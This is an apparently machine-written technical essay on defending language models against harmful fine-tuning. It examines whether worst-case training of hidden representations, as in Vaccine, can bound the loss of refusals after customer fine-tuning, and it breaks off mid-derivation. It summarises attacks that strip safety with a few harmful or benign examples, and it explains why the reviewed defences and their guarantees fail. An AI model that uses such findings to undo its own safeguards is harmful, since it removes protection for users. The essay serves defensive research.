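# Distributionally robust optimization and alignment that survives fine-tuning: can training against worst-case representation shifts bound later harm?

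## How fine-tuning shifts a model's representations, and what robust optimization offers

Distributionally robust optimization trains a statistical model to do well on every data distribution in a chosen set, not only on the data its builders collected. It comes from operations research and statistics, where it is used to guard against future conditions that differ from past data. A developer can train a language model to refuse harmful requests, but the refusals may disappear when someone else trains it further on other data. The same mathematics is relevant to this weakness, and one proposed defence trains the model in advance against the most damaging internal change within a set limit. Whether this limits later harm depends on how fine-tuning changes a model internally and on what worst-case training can guarantee.

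### Layers, weights and fine-tuning

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It maps every token in the text to a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from those below it. Its attention module mixes information between positions in the text, and a second module then processes each position separately. The vector that a layer produces for an input is the input's *hidden representation* at that layer, which some papers call the hidden embedding. Any information about a prompt that affects the answer, including whether the prompt asks for something dangerous, has to pass through these vectors.

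The numbers that fix what each layer computes are the weights. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts them using pairs of a prompt $x_i$ and a wanted answer $y_i$:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $N$ for the number of pairs, and $p_w(y_i \mid x_i)$ for the probability that the model gives the wanted answer. The loss on one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is zero when the model is certain to give the wanted answer and grows as that answer becomes less likely. Training lowers the average loss in many small steps. An epoch is one pass through the data.

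Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which for a model of ordinary size means billions of numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheap alternative: it freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, write the result as

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. The saving is easy to work out. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and a rank $r$ of 8, the correction contains 65,536 trainable numbers against 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

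### Two stages, two parties

The defence assumes that training happens in two stages. In the alignment stage, the provider trains the model on pairs of a harmful prompt and a safe answer. The model's average loss on these pairs is the *alignment loss*, and a low value means that safe answers are likely. In the fine-tuning stage, someone other than the provider chooses the data. With fine-tuning-as-a-service, a customer uploads a dataset, and the provider runs the training and hosts the resulting model. When the weights are public, whoever fine-tunes the model handles the training and hosting themselves.

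*Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, a survey by Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), describes the data a customer uploads by $p$, the share of it that is harmful. It calls the process *harmful fine-tuning* if $p$ is above zero, whether the customer included the harmful data deliberately or failed to filter it out, and *benign fine-tuning* if $p$ is zero. According to the survey, providers usually don't repeat the safety training after each customer's job because the cost recurs with every request and the extra training may worsen the model's performance on the customer's task. A defence applied only during the alignment stage avoids both problems, since the provider pays for it once, before any customer's fine-tuning. It is also the only kind of defence that is included in published weights.

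Researchers evaluate such a defence on two measures. The *harmful score* is the percentage of answers to harmful test prompts that a classifier labels unsafe. *Fine-tune accuracy* is the fine-tuned model's score on the task it was fine-tuned for. Fine-tune accuracy matters because a model that has learned nothing from the customer's data is useless to them, even if it is safe.

A model's harmful score can rise because fine-tuning has broken the model, even if it hasn't become more dangerous. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful prompts with a single character. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

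### How easily refusals break

Several groups reported the problem in October 2023. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for under $0.20. When they tested it on 330 harmful instructions, fine-tuning had raised the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst of five ratings from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, five gradient steps on ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%.

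Harmful data turned out not to be necessary. One epoch on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, took GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8%. (The two starting figures for the same model differ because the system prompts did.)

Three years later, the weakness persists in newer models, though its size depends heavily on how they are fine-tuned. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples. Full fine-tuning raised the harmful score from 6.2% to 75.4%. It also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and a customer who checked for that would probably have rejected the model. With LoRA on the same 100 examples, the harmful score was only 2.4%. But LoRA on 5,000 examples brought it to 44.8% with MMLU still at 65.3%, which is harder to attribute to clumsy training.

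By contrast, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally worsened in the first epoch or two of fine-tuning and then recovered. They used LoRA on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics and science questions, and tracked task accuracy alongside safety. At the last checkpoint, which a practitioner would most likely keep, both of their 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as at the start. Benign fine-tuning therefore damages safety in some cases but not in others.

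Safeguards hold up much worse against deliberate attacks. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, searching for the training settings that did the most damage while lowering the model's score on a test of general ability by at most a tenth. It rated answers from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly they served the harmful request, and every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Size offered no protection; Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after LoRA training on 64 harmful examples. None of the seven alignment-stage defences that the study reimplemented and tested withstood the full set of attacks. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) also found, in its own comparison, that a defence built for one phase of the fine-tuning process rarely holds against attacks from another.

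### Representation drift

Why should training on film reviews or recipes alter the answer to a request for a weapon? The same weight matrices process both. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, set this out for a single attention module. Suppose the module multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W$, and fine-tuning changes the matrix by $\Delta W$. The output moves from $Wx$ to

$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

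so the representation of $x$ shifts by $\Delta W x$. The fine-tuning data determine $\Delta W$, but $x$ can be any prompt at all, including a harmful one that appears nowhere in those data. The *Vaccine* derivation stops at one module with an unchanged input. Higher in the stack the input has already moved by some amount $\delta$, and expanding the product (a step that is not in the paper) gives a total shift of $\Delta W x + W\delta + \Delta W\delta$. Small changes low down can thus grow, or cancel, on the way up.

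*Representation drift* is the size of this shift. Huang and colleagues measured it on the prompts and answers of the alignment dataset, comparing the output of each attention layer in the aligned model with its output in the fine-tuned model:

$$\text{drift}_l(x) = \big\lVert h_l^{\text{after}}(x) - h_l^{\text{before}}(x) \big\rVert_2$$

The double bars denote the L2 norm, or straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. Drift is zero if fine-tuning leaves the representation of $x$ unchanged.

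In the experiment, Llama2-7B was aligned on safe answers and then fine-tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples of SST2, which classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with a varying share of harmful examples mixed in. As that share rose from zero to 20%, the harmful score rose from 48.6% to 60.0%, and the alignment loss and drift also rose. Fine-tune accuracy stayed between 94% and 95%, so a customer who checked only task accuracy would not have noticed the change. Within a single run, the drift began to rise at about step 1,000 and the alignment loss at about step 1,500.

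From this they conjecture that drift causes the loss of alignment. They argue that once a representation has moved far enough, it may no longer encode the information about the prompt that the safe answer depended on.

It is reasonable to conjecture that drift causes harm, but the evidence is thin. More harmful data changes the weights more, and a larger change in the weights could increase both drift and harm without drift causing the harm. The range of measured harm is also narrow, because nearly half of the answers were unsafe even when the fine-tuning data were clean. *Vaccine* in places calls drift the cause, but in their later survey Huang and colleagues call it "a plausible reason".

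Wang and colleagues object that work of this kind compares a model only before and after fine-tuning, and measures the size of a change but not its direction. The first objection is a little unfair to *Vaccine*, which does track drift during a run, but the second is fair because a distance has no direction. Wang and colleagues tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B during benign fine-tuning and projected the movement onto directions found by training a copy of the model on harmful data. Early on, the weights moved fast along those directions while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. Then the movement slowed and the score dropped below 1. If representations behave as the weights did, the same amount of drift could do different amounts of harm. Guo and colleagues go further, arguing that the representations relevant to safety largely survive benign fine-tuning and that the failure arises in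 the last layers, a claim relevant to any direct test of the conjecture.

### Training for the worst case

If representation drift is the danger, a provider could perturb the representations slightly during alignment and train the model to give safe answers anyway. The provider would then have to choose which perturbations to use. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied the corresponding question for weights. Random changes up to a certain size had almost no effect. For Qwen2.5-7B, more than 90% of random directions left the safety score unchanged at the scale tested, with 99% confidence. Yet there was always some direction in which a small change ruined the model. The effect of fine-tuning fell between those of random and worst-case changes, and harmful fine-tuning was close to the worst case for safety. Random noise is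 therefore poor preparation for fine-tuning, because nearly all of it is harmless. Training against the worst direction is safer, though that direction may be much worse than anything a real customer's data would produce.

Distributionally robust optimization makes this preparation precise. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over the data in hand:

$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \hat P}\big[\ell(w; z)\big]$$

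Here $z$ is one example, $\ell(w;z)$ is the loss on it of a model with weights $w$, and $\hat P$ is the distribution that gives every training example equal weight. The robust version inserts a maximum:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{Q\,\in\,\mathcal{U}_\rho(\hat P)}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(w; z)\big]$$

The *ambiguity set* $\mathcal{U}_\rho(\hat P)$ contains the distributions $Q$ that training guards against, which are those within a *radius* $\rho$ of $\hat P$. For any given weights, the inner maximum is the model's highest loss on any distribution in the set, called the *worst-case loss*. The outer minimum selects the weights that make this loss lowest. When $\rho = 0$, the set contains only $\hat P$, and the problem reduces to ordinary training.

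In a small invented example, the two rules lead to different choices between two candidate models. The example has three harmful prompts, each with a safe answer. A loss of 0.1 means the model gives the safe answer with a probability of about 0.90, a loss of 0.5 means about 0.61, and a loss of 1.0 means about 0.37.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average loss | Worst-case loss at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
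| Model A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training selects model A because its average loss is lower. Suppose the ambiguity set contains every reweighting of the three prompts that moves at most a share $\rho$ of the total weight. The worst reweighting for model A moves weight from prompt 1 to prompt 3, and each unit moved adds 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 to the loss. Its worst-case loss is therefore $0.40 + 0.9\rho$, until no weight is left to move. Model B has the same loss on every prompt, so reweighting doesn't change its loss. At $\rho = 0.2$, model A's worst-case loss is 0.58, which is higher than model B's, so the robust rule selects model B.

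Model A has the lower worst-case loss when the radius ρ is below 1/9. Above 1/9, the other model does, and the provider who chooses it accepts a 0.10 higher average loss in exchange for protection against a bad mix of prompts. We can't tell from the formula whether the real shift in prompts is larger or smaller than 1/9.

For alignment the ambiguity set can hold shifts of the representations in place of reweighted prompts. The problem in *Vaccine* has this form:

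$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(w; x_i, y_i, \epsilon)$$

where $\epsilon$ collects the vectors added to the output of every layer, $\rho$ limits their combined length, and the loss is the alignment loss with those vectors in place; Huang and colleagues solve it approximately, with two gradient computations per training step. The gap between prompts no longer decides the outcome. What counts is how steeply the loss climbs as the representations move, so a model with a slightly higher loss and a gentle slope can beat one with a low loss and a steep slope.

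If a provider trains a model to stay safe under every representation shift up to radius $\rho$, how much can real fine-tuning degrade its safety? The provider has to choose $\rho$ before any customer fine-tunes the model, but the drift a customer's data will cause is unknown until the training has run.

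## Stating the guarantee: what must hold for worst-case training to limit later harm

Any guarantee given before fine-tuning has to be conditional on how far fine-tuning shifts the representations. If the shift is no larger than worst-case training allowed for, the alignment loss stays below a known limit. A proof also has to relate the weight changes made by fine-tuning to the vectors that worst-case training adds to representations. The derivation and numerical examples below are original, but each step is elementary.

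### Fine-tuning as a set of added vectors

Let $h_0$ be the vectors that enter the first layer, and let $f_l$ be the function that layer $l$ of the aligned model computes, so that $h_l = f_l(h_{l-1})$ for each of the $L$ layers. An output layer then turns $h_L$ into probabilities. Suppose fine-tuning replaces every $f_l$ with a new function $f'_l$ but leaves the token embeddings and output layer unchanged, as LoRA normally does. The fine-tuned model then starts from the same vectors, $h'_0 = h_0$, and computes $h'_l = f'_l(h'_{l-1})$.

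Now give the old layer the same input that the new layer receives, and call the difference between their outputs $v_l$:

$$v_l = f'_l(h'_{l-1}) - f_l(h'_{l-1}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad h'_l = f_l(h'_{l-1}) + v_l$$

Both models receive $h_0$ at layer 1, and adding $v_1$ to the aligned model's output there gives $h'_1$. Layer 2 therefore receives the same input in both models, adding $v_2$ to the aligned model's output gives $h'_2$, and so on through the last layer. With $v_1,\dots,v_L$ added, the aligned model thus assigns the same probability to every answer as the fine-tuned model does. This equality is exact, even if the weight changes are large.

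For a linear layer with weight matrix $W$, the added vector is

$$v_l = (W+\Delta W)\,h'_{l-1} - W h'_{l-1} = \Delta W\, h'_{l-1}$$

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this form for a single layer to describe ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA and steering in the same terms. Steering adds a chosen vector to a representation while the model runs. If the layer also has a bias (a constant vector added to its output), any change in the bias is added to the sum.

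The input in this formula already includes the shift from earlier layers. The total shift at a higher layer is $\Delta W x + W\delta + \Delta W\delta$, where $\delta$ is the shift arriving from below. The added vector $v_l$ is the sum of the two terms that contain $\Delta W$. The old weights produce the remaining term, $W\delta$, from the shift in their input. Representation drift therefore differs from the added vectors. A single vector added at layer 1 can cause drift in every layer above it, even if fine-tuning didn't change those layers.

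### From added vectors to a limit on the loss

Join the $L$ vectors for a prompt $x$ and its safe answer $y$ into one long vector $v(x)$, whose squared length is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts. By the identity above, the fine-tuned model's loss on this pair equals $\ell(w; x, y, v(x))$, where $w$ still denotes the aligned weights. Suppose the provider has established that

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon_i\rVert\le\rho}\ \ell(w; x_i, y_i, \epsilon_i)\ \le\ \tau$$

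and that $\lVert v(x_i)\rVert\le\rho$ for every pair. Then $v(x_i)$ is one of the vectors that the maximum already considered. Writing $\bar\ell(w)$ for the alignment loss before fine-tuning and $\bar\ell(w')$ for the loss afterwards,

$$\bar\ell(w') \le \tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \bar\ell(w') - \bar\ell(w) \le \tau - \bar\ell(w)$$

If the loss starts at 0.05 and $\tau$ is 0.40, fine-tuning can add at most 0.35.

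The proof is this short because the assumptions do nearly all the work. A provider who wants to limit harm needs four of them:

- **Upper bound:** $\tau$ really is at least as high as the worst-case loss, and is not an estimate from whatever perturbations a search happened to find.
- **Containment condition:** the vectors that fine-tuning adds lie inside the ambiguity set at every step until training stops.
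- **New prompts:** the bound extends beyond the prompts used in the alignment stage.
- **Safe behaviour:** a low alignment loss means that the model's actual answers are safe.

An upper bound and containment alone limit only the loss on the provider's own dataset.

### An upper bound rather than an attack

In *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues solve the inner maximization using a linear approximation of the loss. They prove that, for this approximation, the worst vector of length at most $\rho$ points along the gradient and has length exactly $\rho$. The real network's loss at that vector is only a lower bound on the true maximum, because other vectors of length at most $\rho$ may give a higher loss.

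The loss the method trains on can be far below the true worst case. Suppose the loss depends on a single coordinate $s$ between −2 and 2. It rises gradually from 0.10 at $s=0$ to 0.12 at $s=2$, but jumps to 3 once $s$ falls below −1. The gradient at zero points toward positive $s$, so the method trains on a loss of 0.12 instead of the true worst case of 3. Successful alignment probably makes this mistake more likely. Huang and colleagues chose their settings to bring the alignment loss down to about 0.01, where the slope is likely to be small and may be a poor guide to the loss at a distance of $\rho$.

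Taking more search steps helps, but it does not turn an attack into a bound. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, point out that repeated gradient steps may also miss the worst perturbation. They prove that finding it is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a common component whose output has a kink at zero. Their way around this is to charge the perturbation for its length. Carried over to hidden representations, the idea gives, for every $\epsilon$ of length at most $\rho$ and any price $\gamma\ge0$,

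$$\ell(\epsilon)\ \le\ \gamma\rho^2 + \max_{u}\big\{\ell(u)-\gamma\lVert u\rVert^2\big\}$$

because $\gamma\rho^2$ is at least as large as $\gamma\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2$. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is high enough, the expression in braces has a single peak. Gradient ascent can find that peak, and the right-hand side is then a genuine upper bound.

The bound can be too large to be useful. Setting $u=0$ shows that it exceeds the unperturbed loss by at least $\gamma\rho^2$. With $\rho=2$, a provider who wants to certify an increase of no more than 0.4 needs $\gamma\le0.1$, and the single peak is then assured only if the slope of the loss changes by less than 0.2 per unit of distance. Sinha and colleagues computed certificates for small networks, including a classifier of handwritten digits. The alignment loss of a language model with billions of weights may be far less smooth.

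### One vector for all prompts, or one for each

The formula in *Vaccine* takes the maximum outside the average, so it applies the same perturbation to every prompt. Fine-tuning can shift each prompt's representation differently, since $\Delta W\,h'_{l-1}$ depends on the prompt. The maximum over shared perturbations can therefore be too low to bound later harm.

For example, two prompts might have losses of $0.5+0.2s$ and $0.5-0.2s$, with $s$ again between −2 and 2. If both must use the same $s$, the changes cancel and the average loss stays at 0.5. If each has its own $s$, both losses can reach 0.9. A provider relying on the shared formula would certify an average loss of 0.5, but fine-tuning could raise it to 0.9 while staying within the radius.

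Even a rank-1 LoRA adapter could do this. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), a study of image generators, notes that the adapter's correction $ba^\top$ always adds the same direction $b$, multiplied by a weight $a^\top z$ that depends on the input $z$. If that weight is positive for one prompt and negative for the other, their representations move in opposite directions.

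The *Vaccine* algorithm doesn't match its formula. Each step draws a batch of prompt-and-answer pairs (five in the experiments), computes the gradient of the batch's loss with respect to the hidden representations, and scales it to a total length of $\rho$. Because those representations include separate vectors for every pair and every token, the algorithm, read literally, gives each prompt its own perturbation but makes the whole batch share one budget. If $\rho=2$ is split evenly over five prompts, each gets $2/\sqrt5$, or about 0.89. In the paper's proof, a single example gets the full budget, and the bound derived above requires this for every prompt.

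Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) write the problem that way in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. They take the maximum inside the sum, so each example has its own perturbation vector and its own limit. However, they perturb only one layer.

This matters less in practice if real shifts are similar across prompts, and some evidence suggests they have a lot in common. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters on single layers of Gemma 3 12B, for instance to make it consistently choose risky options. They compared the vectors that an adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example with those it added at 20 tokens of an account of the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 40 vectors lay along one line. However, they ignored the vectors' signs in this comparison,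 and a shared perturbation fails when the signs are opposite.

The part of the shift that is common to all prompts can do harm by itself. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code and averaged the resulting change in its representations over 6,000 coding prompts. They then added the averages, at three times their original length, to the original model's representations. The model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of request they tested, none of which the fine-tuning was about. Training against a shared vector therefore has some value as a defence, but it can't support a guarantee without a bound on the part of the shift that varies from prompt to prompt.

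### Shifts that enter where training added nothing

The location of the vectors matters as well as their length. *Vaccine* perturbs only the outputs of the attention modules. Its experiments also placed the LoRA adapters on the attention modules, so fine-tuning added vectors at the same points that the training had perturbed. A customer who tunes the MLP, the other module in each layer, adds vectors at points that the training did not perturb.

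Those vectors are unlikely to be negligible. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that in a small Llama model, the MLP's output was 40–70% as large in magnitude as the whole layer's output. It also shows that a vector added after an MLP can fully reproduce the effects of small changes to the MLP's last weight matrix, but a vector added before the MLP can't.

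In theory, a single vector can account for changes in several layers, which closes part of the gap. Suppose fine-tuning changes layers 1 to 20 but the ambiguity set allows a vector only at the output of layer 20. Adding the full difference $h'_{20}-h_{20}$ there gives the aligned model the same layer-20 state as the fine-tuned model, so one vector replaces twenty. But that vector must still fit within the radius, and its length is the accumulated drift at layer 20, which may be much greater than the combined length of the vectors it replaces. If fine-tuning also changes layers 21 to 32, a vector at layer 20 generally can't reproduce those later changes.

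In *Targeted Vaccine*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) got better protection by perturbing fewer layers, the opposite of what this reasoning predicts. The harmful score after fine-tuning was 14.60% when they perturbed roughly the first 20 layers and 23.75% when they perturbed all 32. They argue that the last layers matter little for safety and that perturbing them hinders the defense. Whatever the reason, a method can do better in tests while covering fewer of the shifts that a guarantee would have to cover, so success in tests is poor evidence that the guarantee holds.

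### A radius of 2 in a model with 32 layers

The containment condition is demanding even with modest numbers. Take a model with 32 layers and $\rho=2$, the value in the example run that Huang and colleagues published with their code. Suppose fine-tuning adds a vector of length 0.5 at every layer. Their combined length is

$$\sqrt{32\times0.5^2}\approx2.83$$

which is outside the radius, although each vector alone is only a quarter of it. Equal shifts fit only if none is longer than $2/\sqrt{32}\approx0.354$.

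This converts into a limit on the weights. The spectral norm of a matrix, $\lVert\Delta W\rVert_2$, is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, so a linear layer satisfies

$$\lVert v_l\rVert \le \lVert\Delta W\rVert_2\,\lVert h'_{l-1}\rVert$$

If the input to each layer has length 10, containment is guaranteed as long as no layer's weight change has a spectral norm above 0.035. Plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 and a gradient norm of at most 1 in each layer changes each matrix by at most 0.001 per step, so it can reach that limit in about 35 steps. By comparison, the film-review runs in *Vaccine* used 1,000 examples in batches of five for 20 epochs, or 4,000 steps.

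The count of 35 assumes that every step moves in the same direction and that the inputs align with it. Real updates partly cancel, so a run may stay inside the radius for much longer, but the provider couldn't prove that from these figures. Capping the whole model's gradient norm at 1, instead of each layer's, would raise the guaranteed count to 200 steps, which is one epoch of those runs.

Other realistic details make the allowance smaller. The length of 10 has to cover all token positions together. For a text of 100 tokens whose vectors each have length 10, the combined length is 100 and the allowance shrinks to 0.0035, which is three steps. Nor do most people fine-tune with plain gradient descent. AdamW, the method used in *Vaccine*, rescales the gradient so that an early step at full rate moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient is. At that paper's fine-tuning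 rate of 0.00001, one such step on every entry of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns could produce a spectral norm of 0.041. (The paper's own runs used LoRA and raised the rate gradually, so this figure doesn't describe them.)

The size of the shifts allowed also depends on whether $\rho$ limits each layer separately or all layers combined. *Vaccine* applies the limit to all layers combined. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, combine its perturbation with a second defence and scale the vector at each layer to length $\rho$ separately. Their default is also 2, but over 32 layers that allows a combined length of $2\sqrt{32}\approx11.3$. The shifts of 0.5 that exceeded the limit above would be well within theirs.

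The model has to stay within the radius at every step of fine-tuning because the customer decides when to stop and may keep any checkpoint. If the model leaves the radius at step 500 and returns by step 1,000, the bound applies to the final model but not to the checkpoints outside the radius, which may or may not be harmful.

### From the alignment data to new prompts

*Vaccine* aligns its models on 2,000 harmful prompts, and users will make requests outside that set. For this situation, Sinha and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the worst-case loss over the whole population of examples is at most the bound computed on the training sample plus an error term. For a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ training examples, the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$.

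For a language model, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is too large to give a useful bound. Even a single rank-8 LoRA correction has $d = 65{,}536$ parameters, so with $n = 2{,}000$ prompts, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 5.7, before multiplying by constants that depend on the loss. A loss of 5.7 corresponds to a 0.3% probability of a safe answer, so the bound would be loose enough to allow almost any behavior. Sinha and colleagues warn that such bounds "may be too large" for security-critical uses.

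They suggest computing the bound on separate test examples, which is more promising. The aligned weights are fixed before the test prompts are drawn, so the calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights. Suppose the provider computes an upper bound for each of 500 randomly drawn prompts and counts any value above 5 as 5. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, there is at most a 5% chance that the population average of these capped bounds exceeds the test average by more than 0.27.

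The calculation covers only prompts from the population that the provider sampled, but an attacker can write a request unlike any of them. Even if containment holds on those prompts, it may fail on new ones, because the same weight change shifts the representations of different inputs by different amounts.

### From low loss to safe answers

If the loss on a pair is $\ell$, all answers other than the safe one, including harmful ones, have a combined probability of at most $1-e^{-\ell}$. An average loss of 0.40 therefore limits the share of harmful answers on those prompts to 33%, provided that the model samples its answers from these probabilities and that the reference answers are safe.

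The loss must also be summed over the whole answer, whereas training software usually reports an average per token. An average of only 0.0065 per token adds up to 0.65 over a 100-token answer, which allows a harmful share of up to 48%.

That figure of 0.0065 is the alignment loss that Huang and colleagues report after fine-tuning a model trained with $\rho=2$. The same model gave unsafe answers to 49.0% of the test prompts. Fine-tuning accounts for only a small part of this, because the paper reports elsewhere that the model's harmful score was already 43.8% before fine-tuning. Even a guarantee that fine-tuning would cause no degradation would have left the model giving unsafe answers to more than two fifths of the prompts.

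| Radius ρ in training | Alignment loss after fine-tuning | Harmful score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0437 | 54.4% |
| 2 | 0.0065 | 49.0% |
| 10 | 0.0089 | 44.2% |

As the radius increased from 2 to 10, the loss rose and the harmful score fell. The loss is measured on the alignment prompts and the harmful score on unseen prompts, so we can't tell from the table whether the model memorized its safe answers or whether the loss is a poor proxy for safety.

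A high alignment loss can also be harmless. When Huang and colleagues skipped alignment and fine-tuned Llama2-7B on clean film reviews, the model answered a question about how to blind someone with the single word "blind". That answer is very different from the safe reference, so its alignment loss is high, but it gives no useful instructions. As Cao and colleagues lengthened their steering vectors, harmful answers became more common at first, then less common as the output degenerated. The perturbation that raises the alignment loss most may therefore produce nonsense rather than harmful answers. The bound would still be valid, but it would be looser than necessary as a limit on harm. Casper and colleagues try to avoid such irrelevant perturbations by clipping perturbed values to the range seen in the current batch. However, clipping also shrinks the ambiguity set, and fine-tuning can still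 move values outside that range.

What counts as "safe" also depends on the measure. After a harmful fine-tuning run, one version of the defence that Akram and colleagues tested refused 50% of harmful prompts and scored 0.401 on OpenAI's moderation tool, where lower is safer. Another version refused only 20% but scored 0.315. They used only ten prompts, and a repeat of the second version refused 40%, so the ranking may be noise. A provider would still have to decide which of these two quantities the guarantee should limit, since the alignment loss measures neither.

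## Choosing the ambiguity set

Whether a shift satisfies the containment condition depends on the shape of the ambiguity set as well as its radius. In *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) call for a set that is rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, small enough to exclude pathological distributions that would make decisions overly cautious, and easy to fit to data and optimize over. For alignment, the true distribution is that of the representations after a customer's fine-tuning run. Every set described below falls short of at least one of these criteria.

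Data-driven distributionally robust optimization usually assumes a finite sample from an unknown but fixed distribution. The ambiguity set then only has to cover sampling error, and its radius can shrink as the sample grows. Drift caused by fine-tuning doesn't shrink when a provider collects more alignment prompts, so the usual formulas for the set's size don't apply, though the same kinds of set can still be used.

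Let $h_i$ be the representation of alignment prompt $i$ at one chosen layer, and $h'_i$ its representation at that layer after fine-tuning. The subscript now indexes prompts rather than layers. Suppose for now that fine-tuning leaves the later layers unchanged. Adding the drift $h'_i-h_i$ at the chosen layer of the original model is then enough to reproduce the fine-tuned model's answers. The derivations and numerical examples below are original unless a source is named.

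### A limit for each prompt

The simplest set puts a ball of radius $\rho$ around every representation:

$$\mathcal{U}^{\text{ball}}_\rho=\big\{(h_1+\epsilon_1,\dots,h_N+\epsilon_N):\ \lVert\epsilon_i\rVert\le\rho\ \text{ for every } i\big\}$$

This ambiguity set contains every shift in which no prompt's representation moves further than $\rho$, in any direction. The guarantee derived earlier used this set, which has the advantage of limiting the loss on each prompt separately. However, it excludes a shift if even one prompt's representation moves further than $\rho$.

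As with perturbed weights, a drawback of the ball is that training has to prepare for the most damaging direction, even if a real run would do less harm. In a representation with 4,096 coordinates, a random vector of length 2 typically has a component of only about $2/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.03$ along that direction. Wen, Fan and Yang (2026) warn in *3D-Learning*, a study of robust forecasting, that norm limits on individual samples can be overly conservative and can worsen average performance.

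### A limit on the average shift

A Wasserstein ball limits how far the prompts move on average. Think of each old representation as a heap holding $1/N$ of the probability, and of the new representations as the places where the heaps must end up. A transport plan $\pi$ states how much probability $\pi_{ij}$ goes from $h_i$ to $h'_j$. The Wasserstein-2 distance charges the squared length of each move and takes the cheapest plan:

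$$W_2(\hat P,\hat P')^2=\min_{\pi}\ \sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\lVert h'_j-h_i\rVert^2$$

Here $\hat P$ and $\hat P'$ are the distributions of old and new representations, and the transport plan must move all the mass of $\hat P$ so that it forms exactly $\hat P'$. The ambiguity set contains all distributions $Q$ with $W_2(\hat P,Q)\le\rho$, including continuous ones.

Fine-tuning supplies one transport plan without any search, namely to move each prompt's old representation to its own new one. The plan sets $\pi_{ii}=1/N$ and everything else to zero. The cheapest plan can't cost more than this one, so

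$$W_2(\hat P,\hat P')\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert h'_i-h_i\rVert^2}$$

The right-hand side is the root-mean-square drift, which anyone with both models can compute. If it is at most $\rho$, the shift lies inside the Wasserstein ball. When fine-tuning changes many layers, the same argument works if we replace the drift with the joined vector $v(x_i)$ and start every prompt at zero.

Suppose 99 prompts drift by 1 and one drifts by 20. The root-mean-square drift is

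$$\sqrt{\frac{99\times1^2+1\times20^2}{100}}=\sqrt{4.99}\approx2.23$$

so the shift fits a Wasserstein ball of radius 2.3. It doesn't fit a set of per-prompt balls of radius 5, or even 19. If a few prompts resemble the customer's data and move much further than the rest, the Wasserstein ball can be small where the per-prompt set would have to be enormous.

The price of this flexibility is that the guarantee covers only the average. A single prompt can use up the entire budget and move by $\rho\sqrt N$, which for 2,000 prompts and $\rho=2$ is about 89. Suppose that a prompt's answer turns harmful only after its representation has moved at least a distance $D$. If a share $s$ of the prompts turn harmful, they contribute at least $sD^2$ to the mean squared drift, so

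$$s\le\rho^2/D^2$$

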